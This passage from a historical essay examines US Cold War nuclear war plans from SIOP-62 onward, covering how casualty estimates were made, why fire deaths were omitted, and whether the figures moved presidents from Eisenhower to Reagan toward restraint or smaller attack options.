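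The studies in the Atomic Archive document left out famine and covered only direct effects, because analysts had no way to model whether a country would recover. According to the summary, most of the factors they could not calculate, such as shortages of food and medicine, would raise the death toll. Analysts in 1961 could not have included nuclear winter, because scientists did not describe it until the 1980s.

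Fire is a different case because senior officers objected to its omission at the time. Burke and Felt told the Joint Chiefs that SIOP-62's damage criteria ignored heat and radiation. Planners answered, then and for decades afterward, that nobody could predict fire well enough to base plans on it.

Planners had some grounds for leaving out fire. A nuclear explosion starts fires directly through its heat and indirectly through broken gas lines, electrical short circuits and ruptured fuel tanks. The Princeton group cites an estimate that the fire from a one-megaton weapon could have a radius of 4 to 14 kilometers, depending on the weather and the buildings. The largest fire would therefore cover about 12 times the area of the smallest. A planner who had to guarantee 90 percent destruction would not want to rely on an effect that varied so much.

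But an estimate of deaths doesn't need the same guarantee. Leaving out an uncertain effect is the same as assuming it kills nobody beyond those already counted in the Hiroshima rates. The Princeton group instead calculated deaths for fires with radii of 8, 12 and 15 kilometers. They assumed everyone more than 2 kilometers inside the edge of the fire would die, because separate fires would merge before people could escape. In the outer 2 kilometers, they assumed half would die and a third would be severely injured. Beyond the fire, they used the casualty rates from Hiroshima.

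Daugherty and colleagues applied both methods to attacks on the United States in which about 100 one-megaton weapons explode in the air. The table gives deaths in millions.

| Targets | Blast-pressure method | Fire radius 8 km | Fire radius 12 km | Fire radius 15 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centers of the 100 largest urban areas | 14 | 23 | 42 | 56 |
| 101 military factories | 11 | 17 | 29 | 38 |
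| 99 strategic nuclear sites | 3 | 6 | 11 | 19 |

Even the smallest fire raised the death toll in city centers by more than half, and the largest quadrupled it. The number of injured fell because the fire method counted as dead many people whom the blast method had counted as injured. The group also estimated that an attack on American nuclear forces with almost 3,000 warheads would kill 13 to 34 million people. The Pentagon had told Congress in 1975 that a similar attack would kill 3 to 16 million. Fire accounts for only part of this difference, since the group also added targets, counted cancers and assumed that people were more vulnerable to radiation.

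These results depend on a disputed fire model from Theodore Postol, a physicist who argued that a megaton-sized explosion over a city would create a single enormous fire. Postol coauthored the group's later Scientific American article, *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, which estimated 12 to 27 million American deaths and 15 to 32 million Soviet deaths from attacks on each side's nuclear forces. The article used the blast method for the lower end of each range and the fire model for the upper end. This is a reasonable way to treat the uncertainty, and it doesn't claim that the fire model is correct.

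### Why fire stayed out

Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the main study of why fire was left out, attributes the omission to organizational habits. A summary of the book from CISAC, her research center at Stanford, traces the problem to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Officers who wanted to destroy particular buildings needed to know what blast did to structures, so the Air Force hired people who could find out, and they became very good at it. Nobody built up comparable knowledge of fire, and that lack of knowledge became a reason to keep leaving fire out.

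Eden calls the underlying habit of mind an "organizational frame". Her definition, quoted in a review by Hughes, covers what an organization counts as a problem and which solutions it considers acceptable. Hughes suggested that planners might also have found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would. Eden had considered both explanations and found no particular sensitivity about fire among the people who did the calculations, though she allowed that research on senior Air Force officers might find more moral concern. Her account also explains why the omission outlasted the early uncertainty. Planners came close to including fire in the early 1990s, but a decision in 1992 ended the effort.

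The physicist Peter Zimmerman attacked the book in a Physics Today review, *Whole World on Fire* (Zimmerman 2005). He accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy and argued that ordinary government inertia explained the facts. But Eden's own explanation is close to inertia and does not require anyone to have hidden anything. His technical objections are stronger. He wrote that no reliable way to calculate mass fires existed until the 1980s, so the planners of 1961 could not have used one. He also thought Eden had exaggerated the importance of fire by choosing a ground-level explosion, when a skilled planner would nearly always choose an air burst to maximize the blast. Hiroshima was an air burst, but this objection fits SIOP-62 poorly because the Omaha staff assumed surface bursts.

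The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objected that Eden had treated the predictability of mass fire as settled when other specialists still disputed it, and he worried that the computer models behind it contained arbitrary adjustments. Eden acknowledged that she had used her own best judgment and might be wrong about the physics. She had relied on Postol and on Harold Brode, another physicist, whose work the Princeton group also used, so her book and the Princeton figures are not independent evidence that fire would kill so many people. Her explanation of why the Air Force neglected mass fire is stronger, because it would hold even if the true toll from fire were near the bottom of the Princeton range.

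### Would a larger number have restrained anyone?

For an all-out attack, a better model would have changed the total much less than the table suggests. Daugherty and colleagues thought that the toll from an attack with thousands of megatons would hardly depend on the casualty model, because blast and burns would kill practically everyone in the cities. The Joint Chiefs' June 1961 estimate put casualties at 72 percent of the Soviet urban population, which left some room for an increase. If fire had killed all the rest, the urban toll would have risen by 39 percent, or by more if the 72 percent included people who were only injured. An official who had accepted the lower estimate would probably have accepted the higher one too.

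Counting deaths from fire changes the estimate much more for a smaller attack, which a president might be more willing to order. A strike on 99 nuclear sites could look like a usable option beside the full SIOP if it was expected to kill 3 million people, but much less so if it was expected to kill 19 million. Kaysen's low estimate for a raid on Soviet bases could have been corrected in the same way, and a more accurate figure might have discouraged a limited strike.

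A higher estimate for an attack on military targets alone might also have helped to preserve the full plan. Lemnitzer told Kennedy in September 1961 that even such an attack would cause many millions of casualties, because of fallout and because many military targets were close to cities. Sparing the cities therefore had, he said, "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure". The Princeton researchers quoted him approvingly as an argument against attacking nuclear forces at all, but Lemnitzer used the point in his briefing to support keeping SIOP-62 as it was. A higher estimate would have strengthened both arguments.

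Leaving out fire lowered the estimate of deaths, but its largest effect was probably to increase the number of weapons. If planners had counted the buildings each weapon would burn as well as those it would knock down, they would have needed fewer weapons to reach the same damage goals. Bakich, reviewing Eden's book, concludes that the United States bought far more nuclear weapons than it otherwise "needed". Burke made a similar point in December 1960, writing that counting only blast led to "damage levels and population casualties beyond those which appear to be required".

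Correcting it would have reduced the arsenal only if SAC had given up the surplus weapons, and SAC could have found other uses for them. Washington later identified more Soviet nuclear installations, and adding them to the target lists raised the Pentagon's warhead requirements (National Security Archive, 2018).

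## Did the estimates change the war plans?

Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan wanted a different war plan from the one they had, partly because of the deaths it would cause. Another reason they wanted smaller strikes was that a threat to destroy the whole Soviet Union over a dispute about Berlin was hard to believe, so the Soviets might ignore it. The planners gave presidents more options long before they offered any small ones.

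A president could ask for limited options because he was worried about the dead or about credibility, so the request doesn't prove that the death toll moved him. The measurements he asked planners for are better evidence. He would want to know how many people each new option killed if he was worried about the dead, and whether he could use it in a crisis if he was worried about credibility.

### Eisenhower and the origin of SIOP-62

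The war in the NESC's 1958 report began with 553 Soviet weapons exploding on the United States and killing 50 million of its 179 million people. American retaliation killed 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days, about a fifth of the population of the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The United States aimed 100 megatons at Moscow alone. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014), Eisenhower had told the staff to assume an attack on cities and industry as well as military forces. The estimate of 196 million deaths therefore resulted partly from his instructions.

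Gerard Smith, a State Department official, responded to the briefing by questioning the morality of the attack and its excess destruction. Eisenhower said the attack would "paralyze the Russian nation" and thought it would be wrong to require "100 per cent pulverization". In Burr's account, he wanted planners to identify the targets whose destruction "would most economically paralyze the Soviet nation". The deaths may have appalled him, but he was objecting to waste. He set no limit on deaths, and he still wanted an attack that would paralyze a country of more than 200 million people.

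The National Security Archive dates his request for a new study to December 1958. Burr's 2004 account puts it in the fall of 1959, but the staff had finished several hundred pages by 30 October that year, so the earlier date is much more likely. The staff had to find the smallest number of targets that American forces must be able to destroy to "prevail" in a general war. Official policy defined prevailing as surviving as a nation while the enemy lost its "will and ability to wage war".

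Eisenhower had asked for economy, but even the shortest list of targets whose destruction would win a nuclear war was long. The staff also called for a 90 percent probability of achieving the specified damage, because accepting less would raise doubts about whether a target was worth attacking. They warned that Soviet long-range missiles would soon make prevailing "questionable", but planners still built SIOP-62 on the assumption that the United States could prevail.

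Eisenhower approved the optimum mix on 12 February 1960. Kistiakowsky privately found the proposed overkill "appalling", Admiral Burke objected to it, and Eisenhower showed concern about it too. In August he insisted on a fully integrated plan because the services' disagreement over how to fight the first two hours of a war troubled him. "The initial strike must be simultaneous," he said. Integration could save weapons by removing duplicate strikes, but it also produced a single timed attack that was hard to divide.

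That November Kistiakowsky went to Omaha with a letter from Eisenhower that gave him almost as much authority as the secretary of defense. General Power and his staff cooperated only because of the letter. In his report, Kistiakowsky called SIOP-62 the "best that could be expected under the circumstances" and recommended putting it into effect. But he suspected that the damage criteria were producing overkill and unjustified demands for more weapons. He also thought a preemptive strike by the alert force would do so much damage that the rest of the force might be unnecessary.

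The Joint Chiefs' figures partly support him on this last point. Their policy required planners to reach the general level of urban-industrial destruction in the 1959 study, which estimated casualties above 35 percent in the Soviet Union. In June 1961 the Chiefs estimated that the alert force alone would cause casualties among 37 percent of the Soviet population, and the full force among 54 percent. The two estimates used different assumptions, so the comparison is rough. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, disputed a statistical comparison in Kistiakowsky's report between the plan and the study, but the Joint Staff considered the error minor.

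Kistiakowsky briefed Eisenhower days before Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-62. Eisenhower had less than two months left in office, and Burr thinks it was too late for him to change course. Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky's report to Gates, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day Kennedy became president. There is good evidence that the plan alarmed Eisenhower, but none that he ordered a smaller one.

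A chart of expected deaths did lead one officer to ask for a specific change. By Kaplan's account, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, saw a chart showing that the first attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. He asked Power whether the United States could leave China out if it wasn't fighting. Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that killing millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not the American way. In a February 1961 paper, he asked the Joint Chiefs for "precise provisions" for withholding strikes.

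By the time Nixon took office, a president could withhold attacks on entire countries, including China, though this option could save lives only if he used it. The change wasn't due to Shoup alone, since the acting commander in the Atlantic had also asked for more flexibility, and McNamara's Pentagon soon did the same. But his is the clearest case from this period of an official who saw an estimate of foreign deaths, objected and asked for a change that planners eventually made.

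### Kennedy, McNamara and SIOP-63

McNamara began pressing for a new plan before the Joint Chiefs produced their June 1961 estimates. In Omaha that February, he was especially concerned about the damage expected in China, the Soviet Union and the satellite countries. On 9 May the Joint Chiefs sent their commanders a memorandum from McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, which Ellsberg had drafted. Burr counts the memorandum among the first high-level attempts to add selective options and reserve forces to the plan.

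The military defended the existing plan when Lemnitzer briefed Kennedy on 13 September. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff text, SIOP-62 had 14 options, but they were choices about timing, with more of the force launched the longer it had to prepare. The president could also choose not to attack cities, or to attack only air defenses in the satellite countries. Lemnitzer advised against any partial attack because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

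Some of Lemnitzer's reasons were sound in 1961. Later waves of bombers relied on earlier strikes to clear a path through Soviet defenses, and weapons held back might not survive. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military, many of them close to cities, so Soviet leaders might not recognize that an attack on military targets was limited. Lemnitzer also said that nobody could quickly rework the plan once the president had ordered it. That was a good reason to prepare smaller attacks in advance, but he resisted doing so, saying that too many options would cause confusion.

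*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* described the forces McNamara wanted for a different kind of war, in which the United States would respond to a Soviet attack by first striking bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear installations. These strikes were meant to reduce Soviet power and limit further damage to the United States. A protected reserve would remain able to destroy Soviet cities "in a controlled and deliberate way".

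The reserve had a similar purpose. In a December 1961 study for McNamara, the NESC's staff director expected the reserve to improve American bargaining power during a war and deter attacks on American cities. Soviet leaders would have more reason to hold back if their own cities were still standing. The strategy might have spared millions of Soviet civilians, but mainly as a way to protect Americans.

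The planners in Omaha responded with five strike options, which Burr describes as an answer to McNamara's search for alternatives to attacking urban-industrial areas. SIOP-63 took effect on 1 August 1962, and its basic options lasted until the mid-1970s. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives the number of weapons each option required in 1971.

| Option | Targets in the Soviet Union, China and other communist countries | Weapons, 1971 | Installations, 1971 |
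|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and high-level control centers | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | The above, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | The above, plus nuclear forces in cities and 70 percent of urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and conventional forces outside cities, and high-level control centers | 3,200 | 2,100 |
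| Retaliatory | All of these, including nuclear forces in cities and urban industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Even the smallest options needed about 3,200 weapons, almost as many as the full force of SIOP-62. The number of weapons is a poor guide to deaths, because the weapons had changed in ten years and the smaller options avoided urban industry. But a president who wanted to spare cities would still have had to order an enormous attack. A former insider called the plan "five choices for massive retaliation".

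McNamara tried to find out how many people each option would kill. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian covers his review of SIOP-63. On 19 June 1962, two of his aides advised him that the planners had followed his guidance and that he would not need to reject the plan. At a briefing near Omaha the next day, he asked Power for tables showing, for each option, the weapons used, the expected damage, the Soviet forces that would survive and the casualty rates.

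In a written request dated 13 July, McNamara gave the military until 1 October to produce these estimates through war games. The request is good evidence that he wanted to compare the options by how many people they would harm. But he let SIOP-63 take effect two months before he expected to see its casualty rates, so his approval didn't depend on them.

On 14 November the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara their guidance for the next plan, SIOP-64. They called the changes from SIOP-63 "minor in nature" and any significant departure from it "neither necessary nor desirable". The Office of the Historian does not say whether McNamara had received the casualty tables by then. If he had, the tables did not lead the Joint Chiefs to seek a major revision.

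McNamara may have thought he could scale down the attack during a crisis. Years later he said he would have been able to "cut back on the strike options" until it was the right size, and the National Security Archive likewise describes him as confident that he and the president could improvise. This is hard to reconcile with Lemnitzer's warning about reworking SIOP-62 in a hurry, although SIOP-63 did give a president more options. According to Burr, the overkill that had worried McNamara stayed in the plan, and White House officials did not press the Pentagon to redo it until Nixon's presidency.

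### The first-strike force McNamara turned down

Casualty estimates had a more direct role in McNamara's decisions about which weapons to buy. When he rejected the Air Force's first-strike force in 1962, he relied on the estimate that surviving Soviet missiles could kill roughly 50 million Americans. Burr recounts that McNamara told Kennedy this was not an "acceptable" level of damage.

The figure of 50 million gave McNamara a strong argument for the decision but probably did not cause it, since he had taken the same position a year earlier. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, he was already recommending forces designed to avoid a "full first strike capability" by October 1961. He also rejected the opposite extreme, a small force meant only to deter, according to the same memorandum.

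McNamara may also have been arguing against a more ambitious proposal than his opponents wanted. In November 1962 the Joint Chiefs agreed that a full first-strike capability was not feasible and denied that they or the Air Force had recommended one. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their reply includes their complaint that his draft had left out part of an Air Force study it quoted. The Joint Chiefs had reason to soften the proposal once McNamara had rejected it, so their denial doesn't settle what the Air Force originally meant.

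This argument was about American deaths, and avoiding them did not require a less destructive war plan. After McNamara refused to buy enough weapons to make a first strike safe for the United States, planners still kept preemptive options in SIOP-63. Three of the plan's five options were preemptive, and a president could order one if he believed a Soviet attack was imminent.

In September 1963 McNamara also used estimates of Soviet deaths to measure how many weapons were enough. He told Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that deterrence required the ability to destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society", which he defined as killing 30 percent of its population and destroying 50 percent of its industrial capability. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, identifies the conversation as an origin of "assured destruction",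 the standard McNamara used to judge the size of the arsenal.

This standard made a huge death toll a requirement, but it also gave McNamara a reason to stop adding missiles once he could meet it. In December 1963 he recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles and opposed the Air Force's request for 250 or 750 more, which he thought would not "significantly improve the outcome of the war for us". The Minuteman force stayed at 1,000 missiles, but engineers then found ways to put several warheads on each one, so the same number of missiles could hit more targets. In 1970 a State Department official projected that Minuteman and submarine missiles would carry more than 7,000 warheads by 1976.

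A much quicker change came in 1968, when President Johnson revised the instructions under which Eisenhower had secretly delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons. Under the old instructions, if the president was dead or missing during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

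At a meeting on 14 October, Johnson's advisers recommended a limited response against the country responsible, and no nuclear response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson signed new instructions the next day. The instructions clearly reduced what commanders could do on their own, but the published account of the meeting mentions no casualty estimate. Johnson could change these instructions by signing a document, whereas planners had to design any new strikes in the SIOP. The SIOP that Nixon inherited three months later still had only very large options.

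### Nixon and Kissinger's five years of requests

Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, heard their first SIOP briefing at the Pentagon on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. A National Security Council staff paper from about the same time estimated that American forces could kill 90 million people in the Soviet Union, 40 percent of the population, even after a Soviet first strike. Burr writes that the briefing startled both men, partly because they thought the attack options were unbelievable and unusable in a crisis in Europe, the Middle East or Asia.

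The best evidence that the deaths themselves troubled Nixon comes from the diary of H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff. On 11 May 1969 Nixon flew back from Florida on the military's airborne command post and took part in an exercise that probably involved the SIOP options. Haldeman found it "pretty scary" and wrote that Nixon asked many questions, especially about the "kill results". Haldeman added, "Obviously worries about the lightly tossed about millions of deaths."

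The diary entry is stronger evidence than a remark published decades later, but Haldeman was inferring Nixon's feelings from the questions Nixon asked. The next formal request, a study Kissinger proposed in July, had a different stated purpose. He wanted "more discriminating options than the present SIOP", suited to situations a president might actually face in a crisis. At a meeting in July 1970 Kissinger called the SIOP a "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study of it.

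In public, Nixon combined a humane objection to killing civilians with a practical one. In his first annual report on foreign policy, he asked whether a president should have only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians" after a nuclear attack, when giving that order would make the mass slaughter of Americans certain. The practical objection was that an enemy might doubt that any president would give an order with that result.

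Kissinger's requests produced little for several years. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the SIOP was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum. The study he had proposed in July concluded that American command centers could carry out a prepared attack but were not survivable or capable enough to run a limited nuclear war. This was a real obstacle, because a president fighting a limited war would need to keep giving orders after the first strikes.

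In March 1970 Kissinger went to Omaha to learn more about the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan. General Bruce Holloway, the SAC commander, reported that the briefings went well and that his officers had "deliberately" avoided certain aspects of the plan. Kissinger spoke that day to Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official, and appeared skeptical of "limited options" that involved an "enormous number of missiles".

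In early 1972, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird appointed a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research. Its report proposed adding selective and limited options to the existing major attacks. Philip Odeen, who followed the work for Kissinger, thought a limited strike might stop a war "quickly and at a low level of destruction". SAC was also studying options of its own. General John Meyer, its commander, said in April 1973 that designing them properly would require a presidential directive and some time. He also doubted that the Soviet Union would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis.

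Kissinger gave two reasons for wanting the new options at a meeting on 9 August 1973. He said it was "the height of immorality" to have no option except one that killed 80 million people. He also described a "nightmare" in which growing Soviet power and trouble at home tempted someone to "take a run at us". Both statements may have been sincere, but he had spent four years asking for options that a president could use in a crisis, so credibility better explains what he wanted from the planners.

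The directive Nixon signed on 17 January 1974 called for a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options" that would show an enemy both the seriousness of the situation and a desire for restraint. Kissinger had told him that the larger attacks would also have the new aim of preventing the Soviet Union from quickly becoming a major power again. They would target its military, economic and political structures rather than seek the wholesale destruction of "military forces, people, and industry". Burr points out that Kissinger never explained how an attack could destroy those structures without destroying people.

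The Pentagon's detailed guidance that April did little to resolve this. It required planners to inflict moderate damage on facilities making up about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese war-supporting economy, and the damage expectancy could still be 90 percent or higher. It covered limited options only in general terms. Its numerical goals specified the destruction that planners had to achieve, which suggests that saving lives was not its main purpose.

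At the August meeting, a Joint Staff officer had warned that expanding the options might take up to two years. SIOP-5 took effect in early 1976, seven years after the first briefing. Planners had written the guidance into it but had not included the limited strikes that Kissinger had been asking for. Burr's "Is This the Best They Can Do?" is a later study of Kissinger's search for these options.

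Some officials had doubted that limited options would reduce the danger. In December 1973 Kissinger's own planning staff at the State Department warned him that such options might weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. Kissinger wrote that it was a good paper, "though I disagree with much of it". If the staff was right, a limited strike could have escalated until it killed as many people as the full SIOP.

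### Carter, Reagan and the civilian review

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, found in 1977 that the Joint Chiefs had created only a few limited options. The retaliatory attacks in the war plan remained "massive in both direct and collateral damage". Carter ordered a review of nuclear targeting that year, and according to the Defense Intelligence Agency, it concluded that the plan should include more options.

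In Presidential Directive 59, signed in July 1980, President Carter told planners to give due regard to limiting collateral damage in urban areas. Planners were to aim the initial response to Soviet nuclear use mainly at military forces and their control systems, and to prepare options for withholding attacks on other targets. President Reagan signed a similar directive, National Security Decision Directive 13, before the spring of 1982. Burr writes that both presidents set explicit requirements to reduce civilian casualties, which Kissinger's requests had lacked.

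These directives also had a military purpose. Carter's advisers wanted forces that could fight successfully if deterrence failed, and William Odom, Brzezinski's military aide, wanted commanders to be able to strike, look at the results and strike again. In Reagan's directive, sparing political and economic targets at first was meant to give Soviet leaders a reason to settle. As in McNamara's strategy, civilians who survived the first attack would give the United States bargaining power over their government.

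Burr writes that the commanders followed the new guidance "loosely at best". A president could supposedly withhold attacks on cities, but the strikes he ordered would have destroyed those cities anyway. Burr does not explain how, but strikes on nearby military targets are a likely cause. The plan also had no meaningfully limited attacks. Burr wrote in 2007 that limited options became available in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but his 2020 account implies that they were limited mostly in name.

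Civilian officials took years to discover this. Nobody outside the Omaha staff had the job of checking the plan against the president's orders, and the planners thought civilians did not need to know some of the details. In the mid-1980s civilian officials at the Pentagon gained some control over the process. By the late 1980s they and the White House had gotten the planners to produce options that could reduce deaths and destruction. Civilians did not thoroughly review the SIOP until after the Cold War ended.

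This is the best evidence that a demand for fewer civilian deaths changed the attack options, but it is unclear how much a casualty estimate contributed to the change. The records of the review remain classified, and Burr could not establish whether planners estimated casualties for the new options or whether they reduced the expected harm to civilians in practice. The declining Soviet threat may also have made commanders more willing to give up targets. Civilian officials clearly had more access to the plan than before. Carter and Reagan had already asked for fewer civilian casualties, but their orders had little effect while nobody checked the target lists.

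### Legal limits since 2013

In 2013 the Obama administration began applying rules from the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to nuclear targeting. These rules require an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid harm to civilians that is out of proportion to the military advantage. In principle, this makes a casualty estimate part of the decision to attack a target, because judging proportionality requires some idea of how many civilians would die. In January 2023, Burr wrote that the new rules might have led officials to estimate deaths under more restrictive options. He could not tell whether they had, or whether the government still produced such estimates.

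## Did the estimates make leaders less willing to use nuclear weapons?

No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the evidence about restraint comes from discussions of attacks that never happened. The best record is from Kennedy's presidency. He heard three of the NESC's annual briefings, went through two crises that could have led to nuclear war, and briefly considered a plan to strike first.

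### The briefing of July 1961

On 20 July 1961, the NESC described to Kennedy a hypothetical war that began with a surprise Soviet attack in the fall of 1963. The first missiles would come from submarines and target SAC bases. The attack would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright, and fallout at its worst would cover 45 to 71 percent of the country's homes. American retaliation would kill 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month. In excerpts that the National Security Archive published, the NESC's staff wrote that the destruction would "practically defy accurate assessment".

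Kennedy told everyone present to keep even the subject of the meeting secret. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Briefing the president but keeping the public in the dark* (2014), 44 people attended. After Look magazine mentioned the briefing that November, only 11 attended the next one.

Kennedy's remark to Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," may date from this briefing, but accounts disagree about when he said it. The economist James Galbraith collected them in a 1994 article for The American Prospect. Bundy wrote that Kennedy said it in the summer of 1961, as he and Rusk walked to the Oval Office after a briefing on a general war between the superpowers. Rusk dated the briefing "shortly after our assuming office," which suggests an earlier month. Kennedy's biographer Richard Reeves linked the remark to a September briefing. July is the most likely date, because Bundy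 described a net assessment, which was the NESC's job, and the known September briefing was about SIOP-62.

Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, remembered a different reaction. He said an Air Force general presented the briefing "as though it were for a kindergarten class", that Kennedy walked out in the middle, and that "we never had another one". The last claim is wrong, because Kennedy attended the briefings of 1962 and 1963. Gilpatric may also have confused one briefing with another, since the NESC's director in 1961 was an Army general and an Air Force general succeeded him in 1962. If Kennedy did walk out, he may have been annoyed by the presentation rather than horrified by the deaths.

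Rusk made the strongest claim for the briefing's effect, writing in his memoirs that it convinced any doubters "that a nuclear war must never be fought". But a page later he said he would never have taken part in ordering a first strike, "with the possible exception of a massive conventional attack on Western Europe". That exception covered the war the White House feared most that summer, one that began with a fight over Berlin.

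Kennedy didn't rule out nuclear weapons in the following days either. That weekend he received a paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Bundy said made a "deep impression" on him. Schelling argued that the United States should be able to use a few nuclear weapons in Europe, under the president's tight control, more to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war than to destroy targets. On 25 July Kennedy said on television that the United States would not be driven out of Berlin. He asked for more military spending and called up 150,000 reservists, but warned that a mistake could cause more devastation in hours than all the wars in history. He seems to have been horrified by the prospect of all-out nuclear war but still interested in the option of a limited one.

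### Was the briefing a plan for a first strike?

Galbraith thought that Kennedy had been shown a plan for an American surprise attack, not just an estimate. His evidence was a page of notes by Vice President Johnson's military aide, Colonel Howard Burris. Johnson had missed the meeting. According to the notes, Lemnitzer explained that the report assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963", but Burris did not record which country was attacking.

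Galbraith concluded that the attacker was the United States. Kennedy had asked whether anyone had ever assessed the damage that a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. He also asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, and Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that it would be much less effective because fewer missiles would be involved. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles and expected its lead to grow, so Galbraith inferred that the missiles were American and that late 1963 would be the best time to use them. Finally, Kennedy asked how long people would have to stay in fallout shelters, and was told about two weeks. Galbraith thought this referred to fallout drifting back from an American attack.

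Burr replied that Galbraith had confused a study with a plan. The summary of the 1961 report, which Burr published 20 years after Galbraith's article, describes a Soviet surprise attack followed by American retaliation, which settles what the briefing was about. Dulles's answer and the question about shelters make just as much sense if the missiles were Soviet. And if Kennedy had just watched a presentation of a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union, he would have had little reason to ask whether anyone had ever assessed one.

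Galbraith's broader suspicion has more support. SIOP-62 already included a preemptive option, and Burr himself points out that the NESC's reports for 1962 and 1963 described hypothetical wars in which the United States attacked first. But Galbraith conceded that a single meeting could not show what American policy was.

The notes are useful evidence about Kennedy even though Galbraith misread the report. Kennedy had just heard that a nuclear war could kill 71 million Americans, but he still asked what an American first strike would do to the Soviet Union. Lemnitzer promised to answer him in private. Kennedy may have wanted to know whether striking first would save American lives, or he may have been testing an idea he expected to reject.

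### Kaysen's smaller attack

Seven weeks later, in his paper on Berlin, Kaysen asked whether there was a "more effective and less frightful operation" than SIOP-62. As a possible answer, he offered a sketch of a small first strike on bomber bases and missile sites, with perhaps fewer than a million Soviet deaths.

Most American forces would stay in reserve. The United States would then tell Khrushchev that it would attack his cities only if he attacked American ones. Kaysen hoped that a low death toll would also reduce the Soviet "urge for revenge". So he had both a humane reason to spare Soviet civilians and a practical one, which was to help protect Americans.

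The low estimate made a first strike easier to consider. Five hundred thousand deaths is more than the number of American troops who died in the Second World War, but it looks small next to 54 percent of the Soviet population. Kaysen encouraged the comparison by writing that the choice might be "between 'go' and SIOP-62" rather than between attacking and holding back. A president who accepted this could see the smaller attack as a way to save lives, although he could also end the crisis without ordering either attack.

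The same paper contained a strong argument against the attack. In an appendix, Kaysen estimated that the full Soviet force could deliver between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons. Even a few megatons landing on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, mainly because so many lived in New York and Chicago. "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill," he wrote. So a raid that destroyed nearly the whole Soviet force could still lead to millions of American deaths.

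Kennedy may never have seen that estimate. He received Smith's summary of Kaysen's paper, which repeated the prediction of Soviet deaths. The summary's declassified text gives no number of American deaths and lists only what they would depend on, such as how many Soviet weapons survived and whether people had shelter. Taylor could have given Kennedy the figures in conversation. If he didn't, Kennedy lacked the estimate that made the attack look reckless and had only the prediction of Soviet deaths, which made it look acceptable.

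Kaysen's colleagues disagreed about the proposal for different reasons. Lemnitzer did not object to striking first, Burr notes, because American plans already allowed it. Civilians were angrier, according to Kaplan, who interviewed Kaysen for his 1983 book *The Wizards of Armageddon*. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel and speechwriter, told Kaysen he was crazy. Marcus Raskin, another member of the national security staff, compared such work to engineering for the Nazi death camps. SIOP-62 would have killed far more people, but Kaysen's plan may have alarmed Sorensen and Raskin more because a president might actually order it.

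Taylor's questions to Lemnitzer suggest that the paper got Kennedy to consider a limited first strike, but there's no good evidence that he came close to ordering one. Burr, summarizing Kaplan's research, writes that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev had begun a private correspondence, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a settlement over Berlin. Kennedy never had to choose between losing a battle there and starting a nuclear war.

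### The stalemate of September 1963

The NESC's next report, in 1962, gave Kennedy less reason for caution. It described a hypothetical war that began in 1965, when North Vietnam invaded South Vietnam and Laos, and grew into a nuclear war with China and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union struck first in one version and the United States in the other. Millions died on both sides in each version, but the NESC concluded that "the net balance" would favor the United States.

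Kaysen had already criticized this way of judging a war. His example was a war in which the United States lost 30 percent of its people and the Soviet bloc lost 60 percent, so that the United States had "somehow or other" won. Wellerstein described the reasoning to the Center for Public Integrity as "who dies a little bit less than the other guy". A president who accepted this reasoning could hear a very high estimate of American deaths and still think he would win.

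The Cuban missile crisis began about two months after that report. By one count, the United States had about 2,000 bombers and more than 200 long-range missiles, while the Soviet Union had 135 long-range bombers and a few unreliable missiles. Kennedy chose a blockade and resisted pressure to bomb the missile sites in Cuba. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* attributes the settlement to fear on both sides that an accident or miscalculation would start a war neither wanted. The favorable balance in the NESC's report didn't make Kennedy willing to risk that war.

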